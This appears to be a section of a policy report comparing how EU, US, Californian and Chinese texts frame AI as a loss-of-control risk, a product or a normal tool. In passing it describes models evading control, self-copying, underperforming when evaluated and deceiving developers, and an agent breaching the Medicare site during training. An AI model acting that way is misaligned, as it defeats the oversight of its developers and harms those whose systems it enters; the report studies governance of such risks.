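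Most of these examples show only that politicians pay attention to people who fear catastrophe, not that policy is locked in. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so that policy was evidently not locked in. Bareis and colleagues also count Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, although he thinks the real danger is fear of AI. For their own research, they reviewed 81 academic papers and found many bold claims with little support. That is relevant to whether governments should believe the warnings, but it doesn't measure what governments did after hearing them.

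Bengio's appointment is their best example, because the finished code makes loss of control a standard part of risk assessment. Companies hire staff to do these assessments and officials come to expect the results, so the practice could easily outlast the fears that led to it. There is less evidence that attention to loss of control has crowded out other concerns. The AI Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring, and those bans address harms to people's rights rather than loss of control.

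### Loss of control as a legal term

The EU's code explains how makers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). California enacted SB 53 two months after the code was published, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025.

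| Text | What losing control means | What follows | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Assess the risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, report serious incidents | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California's SB 53 | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Law, with civil penalties |
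| China's framework | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people | Test systems according to their risk, register the most capable | Guidance |

The Chinese definition is the closest to the alien frame and has the weakest legal force.

Under the EU code, loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess. The others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company must keep assessing its model and adding safeguards until every risk is acceptable. This is a kind of conditional ban, since a model whose risks never become acceptable should not reach the market, but the company itself writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

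The text gives dry definitions of several alarming ideas. It defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", so the term covers both a disgruntled employee and a model that copies itself out of secure storage. Its definition of "deception" includes a model underperforming when it detects that it is being evaluated. An engineer can look for such behaviour without deciding whether the model is an alien mind.

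The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms, such as damage to someone's health. OpenAI took a month to write to the Australian government about its breach of the Medicare site. If the code had applied and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had five days to report it.

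These deadlines affect few companies. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, people who drafted the chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations. The site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show that they comply with the law without following the code. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

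California's legislators define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by escaping its developer's control, or by doing something without meaningful human oversight that "would constitute the crime of murder" if a human did it. This wording compares the model to a criminal, but a court would not have to decide whether the model intended anything.

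The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This covers some of the period before release that ordinary product rules may not cover. All developers of such models, including smaller ones, must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

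But a loss of control counts as a critical incident in California only if it kills or injures somebody, or does damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk, such as destroying more than $1 billion of property. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls falls into a separate category of critical incident, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach, which hurt nobody, would probably not have met any of these tests.

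### Access and export controls in the United States

The US government took stronger action against particular models in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

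The order and the export controls rest on different ideas. The word "voluntary" presents the companies as partners who will show officials their work. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals and other dangerous users, so they fit the Promethean frame. Officials can use them without showing that a model might escape human control.

It is harder to find out which fears persuaded officials in June. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The officials' use of a trade power suggests a concern about who could use the models, but they may have chosen it because it was available and quick. For 19 days Anthropic faced something close to a deployment ban on two models, under that trade power rather than a law about losing control of AI.

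### Why the warnings lead to tests and reports

Official texts that warn of losing control have so far led mainly to rules on evaluation, reporting and access. The EU's conditional limit on release is the main exception. This pattern arises partly because the sample includes only texts that governments have adopted. It leaves out proposals to ban superintelligence, which use the same language but have not been enacted. Strict proposals on most subjects fail more often than mild ones, so the pattern may have more to do with legislatures than with the phrase "loss of control".

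Sunak cited uncertainty, which is a reasonable explanation. A government that does not know how dangerous a model is can learn something by testing it, and gives up much less than it would by banning it. But a test is useful only if a bad result would change what happens next. The British institute could at most warn people, while the EU code requires a company to reduce a risk that it finds unacceptable. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to start with tests, but it does not explain why a government would not give itself the power to act on the results.

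Legal drafting explains why metaphors of gods and monsters disappear. A prosecutor cannot prove that a machine is "beyond our understanding", but can prove that a company missed a 15-day deadline. Drafting does not explain the absence of bans, because a ban can be just as precise. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and SB 53 both use a computing threshold, which the first combines with a list of traits and the second with a count of casualties.

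The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that their approaches might differ and left each government to choose its own rules. The need for a coalition best explains this. Sunak could talk about extinction when he spoke only for Britain, but a week later he needed the agreement of the United States, China and many countries that were more interested in getting access to AI than in restraining it. California had no foreign governments to satisfy, so its choice of light duties needs another explanation.

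Industry pressure is the most convincing explanation for why California's rules became lighter. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable, as Bareis and colleagues describe. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it. The governor then commissioned an expert report, which strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, built the report's findings into SB 53. Legislators still described the danger as catastrophe, and SB 53 explicitly names loss of control, but its duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047.

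Governments also wanted the companies' cooperation. Sunak boasted that they had trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models", and in the same speech he promoted the country as a place for them to invest. He could hardly have expected them to keep offering that access if he had threatened to outlaw their work. In California, the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Much of the new law required those companies to do what they were already doing.

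## Documents that treat AI as a product

California's SB 53 requires a company to report an AI model that kills or injures people, but it gives victims no new way to claim compensation. Lawmakers who want to create one usually start by calling AI a product. That term has shaped the AI law now in force in Europe more than "demon" or "stolen fire" has.

### What "product" means to a court

In October 2026 Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), complained that when a phone charger explodes in somebody's house, "we never call it innovative". People call it junk and make the manufacturer pay, and she wanted the same for AI, Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. A judge cannot award damages because of this passing comparison, but it may persuade other MEPs, and experiments can test whether such comparisons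 change whom people blame.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines a product as any movable thing, including electricity and software. Classifying software as a product determines which questions a court asks, whether or not anyone finds the classification persuasive. The maker is whoever develops the product, has it made or puts their own name on it. The product reaches the market when a business first supplies it in the EU, even free of charge. It is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and judges must consider any ability to keep learning after its release. The maker pays for the harm, and if the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer.

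Van Sparrentak's demand would be the same without the phone charger comparison. But if the directive's definition didn't include "software", someone injured by a faulty app would first have to argue that an app is a movable thing.

Legal categories often begin as metaphors, however. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"*, argue that legal metaphors help make unfamiliar things understandable and are more than superficial devices. The law classified electricity by analogy long before AI. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, counts electricity as a product when its distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of physical goods. The European definition of a product lists electricity without requiring an analogy.

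### The AI Act's safety rules

The AI Act mostly tries to prevent harm rather than compensate people for it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk, from systems that the Act bans to those it leaves largely alone. Among the systems it allows, the Act regulates high-risk ones most strictly. Some are components of products that already have safety rules, such as surgical robots. Others stand alone and affect people's chances in life, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit.

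FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the duties for standalone high-risk systems, which include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and automatic logs, allowing for human oversight, and checking before sale that the system meets the requirements (a conformity assessment). The EU regulates lifts and toys in much the same way. Legislators set general requirements, standards bodies write the technical details, and the law presumes that a maker who follows those standards has complied. Nizza (2025) used software to compare the vocabulary of the Act with that of recent US executive orders on AI, and found the European text dense with legal and procedural terms such as "compliance" and "provider".

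This approach is hard to apply when the standards aren't ready. According to the law firm CMS, the duties for standalone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and guidance were late and governments were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. The EU therefore postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes for the change, 57 against and 174 abstentions. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* notes that the same regulation amends the rules on machinery and aviation safety, partly so that machinery makers do not face two overlapping sets of product rules.

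Engineers have long experience of testing whether a lift stops between floors, but far less of testing whether a recruitment system treats applicants fairly. The delay may therefore be a sign that AI fits this kind of law less well than lifts do.

Enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models, whose code of practice covers loss of control, began on time. About three weeks later, the Commission began asking companies how they were complying, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, cited in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

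| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules, for products that reach the market from that day |
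| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The liability rules originally covered products released "after 9 December 2026", which left out anything released that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to 8 December. Some countries will miss the date anyway, because each government has to write the directive into national law. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had finished consulting on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until it does, an Austrian injured by a new app may have to rely on the older law.

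### Nine bans in a product law

If calling AI a product led to liability, the AI Act would be an odd result. It has no general scheme for compensating people, and Article 5 bans nine practices outright. Besides the new ban on sexual images, it forbids:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring, meaning rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment
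- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or security footage to build databases for facial recognition
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
- using people's bodies or faces to deduce certain protected characteristics
- identifying people remotely in public places, in real time, for law enforcement

Some of these bans have exceptions.

Ordinary product law also bans things, such as toys that might choke a child, because something is wrong with the product, whereas a social scoring system would be illegal even if it worked perfectly. Several of the Act's bans also depend on who is using the system and where. Employers generally may not use AI to read their staff's emotions, but emotion recognition elsewhere can be legal, though classed as high-risk. These bans target what people do with AI, and they are based on human rights rather than product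 safety. The ban on sexual images is the closest to an ordinary product ban, because it applies to systems that generate a particular kind of material. Legislators added it through the omnibus, a package meant to make the Act easier for companies to follow.

A researcher who looked only at the Act's metaphors would probably miss the product frame. In *Artificial Intelligence Through the Lens of Metaphor*, Ye and Li (2024) built a corpus from the Act's text and identified its metaphors using Lakoff and Johnson's theory and critical metaphor analysis. They found that the Act draws most often on journeys, human beings, war and objects. They describe the Act's overall orientations as tool, dependency, human and risk.

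"Product" is in neither list. The word is literal in a law about goods on a market, so a search for metaphors misses the idea that organises much of the Act. A study of one law also cannot show which metaphors go with which rules, because the Act combines bans, safety checks and very light duties, and the same four sources of metaphor appear throughout. *Human like or a tool?* (Reed, 2025), which compares the Act with the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, is still research in progress.

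### Who pays in Europe

The Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. This can be very hard with AI, because the company usually holds the evidence and few people can interpret it.

The European Union therefore made several changes in the claimant's favour. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, so a breach of the AI Act's safety duties could help a claimant win compensation. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect,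 or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company that can still update its software after the sale is also liable if it fails to provide an update needed for safety. It cannot avoid this liability with a contract disclaimer.

The Commission had planned a second law alongside this one, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people sue whoever was at fault, including a business that used AI carelessly as well as the company that made it. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that the fault led to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

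In the October debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a more practical reason. He told MEPs that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were very reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon. He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, a Socialist MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that this was not enough, because fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, thought the AI Act gave Europe a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet.

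The MEPs were arguing about how many rules Europe needs, not about what AI is. Kokalari could accept that AI is a product like any other and still oppose a new liability law.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill to create federal product liability for AI. The bill calls every AI system a "covered product" and defines an AI system as any "software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. A tool is therefore one kind of product under the bill, although the two words often suggest blaming different people.

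A claimant could win in four ways. They could show that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it, and that this failure caused the harm. Or they could show that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, in which case the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". To prove a defective design, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable.

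Durbin and Hawley's bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. People who describe AI as alien often stress that developers do not choose everything it learns to do. Durbin and Hawley accept this, but treat unexpected behaviour as part of what the developer made. A company therefore could not easily defend itself by saying that nobody designed the behaviour that hurt someone.

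A business that uses another company's AI would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It might also have to pay if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. States could keep their own stronger protections. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* that people could sue over harm that happened before the bill became law, which raises concerns about fairness. The question may not arise soon. *AI LEAD Act*, wtfvote.us' page tracking the bill, still lists its latest step as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

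### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have had to decide what AI is without a statute that defines it. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to chatbots on its app, Character.AI. The company and its co-defendants, including Google, asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the constitutional protection of free speech barred Garcia's claims.

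On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Courts do not generally treat ideas and words as products, and had earlier refused to apply product liability to the ideas in violent video games or the text of Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida court had accepted that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product when a man claimed that its design had distracted the driver who hit him.

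The judge applied this distinction to the chatbot. Garcia complained about what the chatbots had written to her son, and also that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects like these, rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

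The companies supported their free-speech argument by comparing the chatbot to video games and other protected media. The judge replied that they had to show how it was similar, since resemblance alone was not enough. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so the companies had to explain what made a language model's output expressive in the same sense. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. People who compare AI to demons, fire or bombs in speeches and essays rarely have to justify the comparison in this way.

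The ruling decided only whether Garcia's case could continue, and at that stage the judge had to take her allegations as true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Lawyers disagree about what the Garcia ruling means for other cases. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, places it in a line of rulings on how digital services are designed and function, which began with social media cases. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes it as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI harms. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this may offer "false hope". The sceptical reading seems safer for now, since another judge could easily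 decide that a chatbot's human mannerisms are part of its expression.

| Text | What it treats as a product | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI systems on the EU market, with most duties for high-risk ones | The technical standards |
| Product Liability Directive | All software supplied commercially | How courts will judge systems that keep learning |
| AI LEAD Act | Every AI system, including its unexpected behaviour | Whether Congress will pass it |
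| *Garcia* | The design of an app, but not the ideas it conveys | Whether a chatbot's output is speech, and whether other courts will agree |

### Choosing the category for its consequences

Three of these four texts connect products with liability, but this is partly true by definition, since product liability requires a product. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, lists "classify AI systems as products" among the things the AI LEAD Act would do, so that people can bring product liability claims. Durbin argued that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety. The senators were open about wanting victims to be able to sue, and they picked the category that would allow it, so the remedy they wanted explains the product label at least as well as the reverse.

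Hawley has since sought liability under a different description of AI. On 30 September 2026 he chaired a hearing at which he called for new AI rules, putting him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. In a year the danger had changed from chatbots that harm teenagers to agents that break into computers, and the usual description had changed from "product" to "rogue", but Hawley still wanted to hold companies liable for the harm.

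Other politicians have linked liability to different descriptions of AI. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, wants liability to be part of an international inspection system modelled on the one for nuclear energy. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing American law covers rogue agents.

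Policies that describe AI as a "product" can also include stronger measures. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were discussing a bill to make companies responsible for designing safe AI "products", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

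### The harms that product law misses

Critics object that product law applies too late to cover accidents in training, such as the Medicare breach in Australia. A maker can avoid liability under the European directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. For this reason, Van Sparrentak wants a new liability law that covers testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

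The directive also contains a development-risk defence, which protects a maker who can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. A company might use this defence if MIRI's researchers are right that nobody can read a neural network's goals from the finished system, but showing that its own staff missed the defect would not be enough. The relevant knowledge also includes what scientists learn while the maker still controls the product, so the defence should get weaker as researchers publish more about how AI systems fail.

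Harms to people's rights are a bigger gap. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover the harm to a woman whom a recruitment system rejects because of her sex. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive covers injuries that AI agents cause but not money they lose, such as a user's savings. Pagallo's *LLMs meet the AI Act* (2025) uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot control what he has started, to discuss companies whose language models create risks of discrimination. Most other writers who use such images are worried about physical catastrophe.

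Defenders of product law can reply that it gives injured people a remedy now. Somebody hurt by a faulty app in 2027 can sue in an ordinary court, demand the company's documents and win without showing that anyone was careless. They will not have to wait for researchers to agree on whether AI has goals, or for governments to sign a treaty.

This is a good reply for physical injuries, but it doesn't help the rejected job applicant. While still treating AI as a product, legislators could fix that by covering more kinds of harm, as Durbin and Hawley do when they include financial and reputational injury, and they could also extend liability to systems still in development.

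Very large disasters are a harder problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a company has assets of *A* and that its system has a chance *p* of causing harm worth *H*. The most it can expect to pay is:

p × min(H, A)

If the company has $500 billion and the harm would be $10 trillion, it expects to pay at most a twentieth of the expected damage. Even if every victim could sue and win, the company would have little financial reason to spend more than that on precautions.

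## Documents that treat AI as a tool or ordinary technology

People who expect AI to behave like electricity or the internet worry less about an accident too large for any company to pay for. They often call AI a tool, but they disagree about what governments should do. Some want governments to leave AI alone, while others have proposed a British national champion and a tax on AI companies to fund journalism. A school district could also see AI this way and still ban children from using it.

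### From "normal technology" to resilience

The most detailed argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and object to treating it as a separate species. They count electricity as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it.

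The prediction is mainly about how quickly AI will change the economy. A laboratory can improve its methods suddenly, but the economy changes only after companies have built applications with those methods and people have learned to use them, which takes decades. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

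In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved enormously since then, but faster progress in the laboratory does not necessarily mean faster adoption. In November 2026, Vinsel still thought people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*).

Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people will keep control. They care less about intelligence than about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Narayanan's 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, takes its title from this distinction. In their account, people lose control if AI systems first become capable enough to gain great power and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable, so they concentrate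 on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step by limiting what a system is allowed to do, however capable it is. Engineers can give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that ordinary caution would prevent much of the harm from AI systems that take instructions too literally. In its example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with an important decision.

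These assumptions lead them to reject nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. Such attempts include requiring licences to build it and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The necessary knowledge is already widespread, so governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce these limits. If only a few companies could offer powerful models, one flaw could affect everybody who relied on them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

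"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when things go wrong. For example, it recommends better email filters and staff training against phishing, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The paper sorts such measures into four groups.

| Measures | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
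|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build expertise | Research funding, transparency duties, technical staff in government | Still useful |
| Prepare for particular harms | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open models, competition, several regulators | May make it harder to control |

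They acknowledge that the policy in the last row is a gamble, and want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. They also support safety regulation where market forces are not enough, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, so "light regulation" is a poor label for their programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation behind the strongest case for a ban, which multiplies the chance of catastrophe by its size. They argue that any figure for that chance is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases to count and no precise model to work from. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is a good reason to distrust precise percentages but a weaker reason to encourage open models, because that policy also depends on a judgement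 about the danger, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

On accidents, "AI as Normal Technology" favors comparing AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A reactor accident does most of its harm nearby, so governments had no reason to race one another towards unsafe reactors. The paper leaves out military AI, so a reader could accept its whole argument and still share CNAS's worries about China's armed forces.

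Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their argument in plainer terms in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title for the original essay in an ideal world. Their main claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. If that is true, resilience is a sensible policy whether or not anyone calls AI a tool.

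The Medicare breach is a problem for this claim, because OpenAI's agent got into the Australian site during a training exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to the internet is a kind of deployment. But rules about deployment would then have to apply inside the laboratory, and their 2025 essay approved of regulators who focus on how people use AI rather than on its development.

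### How the authors' position changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted about half of the thesis that AI is a normal technology. He agreed that it was changing jobs slowly, but thought its dangers could grow fast enough to justify extraordinary measures, such as restricting what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They separated two arguments that readers had often conflated. Their forecast about jobs depends on slow adoption, but their view of misuse cannot, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well defenders prepare.

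They also conceded that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They called export controls on chips "a modest intervention", although their 2025 essay had listed hardware export controls among the nonproliferation policies governments should reject. They still preferred resilience because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could provide only months of delay.

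The same essay described an extraordinary intervention as one that acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. It warned that governments that failed to invest in resilience would end up taking such measures anyway. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, an action that fits at least the last two parts of the description.

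Kapoor and Narayanan have become more willing to accept that AI can work alone. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in the pair's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

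In July 2026, Narayanan told a conference of machine learning researchers, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had written that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. The two statements may differ less than they seem to, since Narayanan still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. But the newer one gives critics a clear test. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress, expects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions irrelevant.

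In the same talk, Narayanan said that "normal" does not mean "like a hammer or a toothbrush". This makes "tool" an awkward word for his view, since many people picture a hammer when they hear it.

### Adoption and light regulation in Washington

The Trump administration shares one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main premises. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the main text of a plan that the White House published in July 2025. Officials wrote that "limited and slow adoption" holds AI back, especially in large organisations, and that the supply of models is not necessarily the problem. They wanted a "try-first" culture in American industry, places where companies can "rapidly deploy and test AI tools", and more AI in government.

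To speed up adoption, America's AI Action Plan told agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also told them to consider limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and to review investigations that might "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". This is nearly the opposite of what the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act want.

Some of the plan's language is less practical. Its full title begins "Winning the Race", and its introduction promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Officials also insist that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. The tool and Promethean frames are compatible here, because a country can race to use a tool as well as to invent one.

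The officials admit that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood". MIRI's researchers want to stop developing such systems for this reason, while Sunak wanted to test them. The American plan instead proposes research on how models work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces cannot make full use of systems they cannot predict.

Without the metaphors of a race and a renaissance, the officials argue that Americans would be more productive if they used AI more, and that they are adopting it too slowly. This supports encouraging adoption, but it doesn't show that deregulation is the best way to do so. The plan itself lists distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes of slow adoption, and these are reasons to write some rules. *AI as Normal Technology* gives small drones as an example. The numbers of registered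 drones and certified pilots rose rapidly after the US aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016.

The Federation of American Scientists' briefing book *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) says that views about what kind of technology AI is shape the measures policymakers favour, often implicitly. But the shared premise of slow adoption seems to have had little influence on those measures. It accompanies deregulation in the White House plan, while Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and adoption a false one.

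In March 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, chaired a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". The notice, in Hill Heat's *AI Safety, Productivity, and Health Care* (2026), called AI "a technology as transformative as the internet". According to Nimitz Tech's *Less Hype, More Help* (2026), the discussion was about AI as a tool to augment human work. Budd also made a comparison with China in his announcement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, where he spoke of staying ahead "in the AI race".

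Three of the four witnesses who testified to the Senate panel came from industry, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). Brittany Ng of Siemens said that industrial AI had halved machine downtime, and asked lawmakers to distinguish it from consumer AI in any new rules. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, said that AI would help doctors rather than replace them. The Mayo Clinic's experience supports this so far. In 2025 Prospect reported that the hospital was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and that its number of radiologists had grown 55% since Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists.

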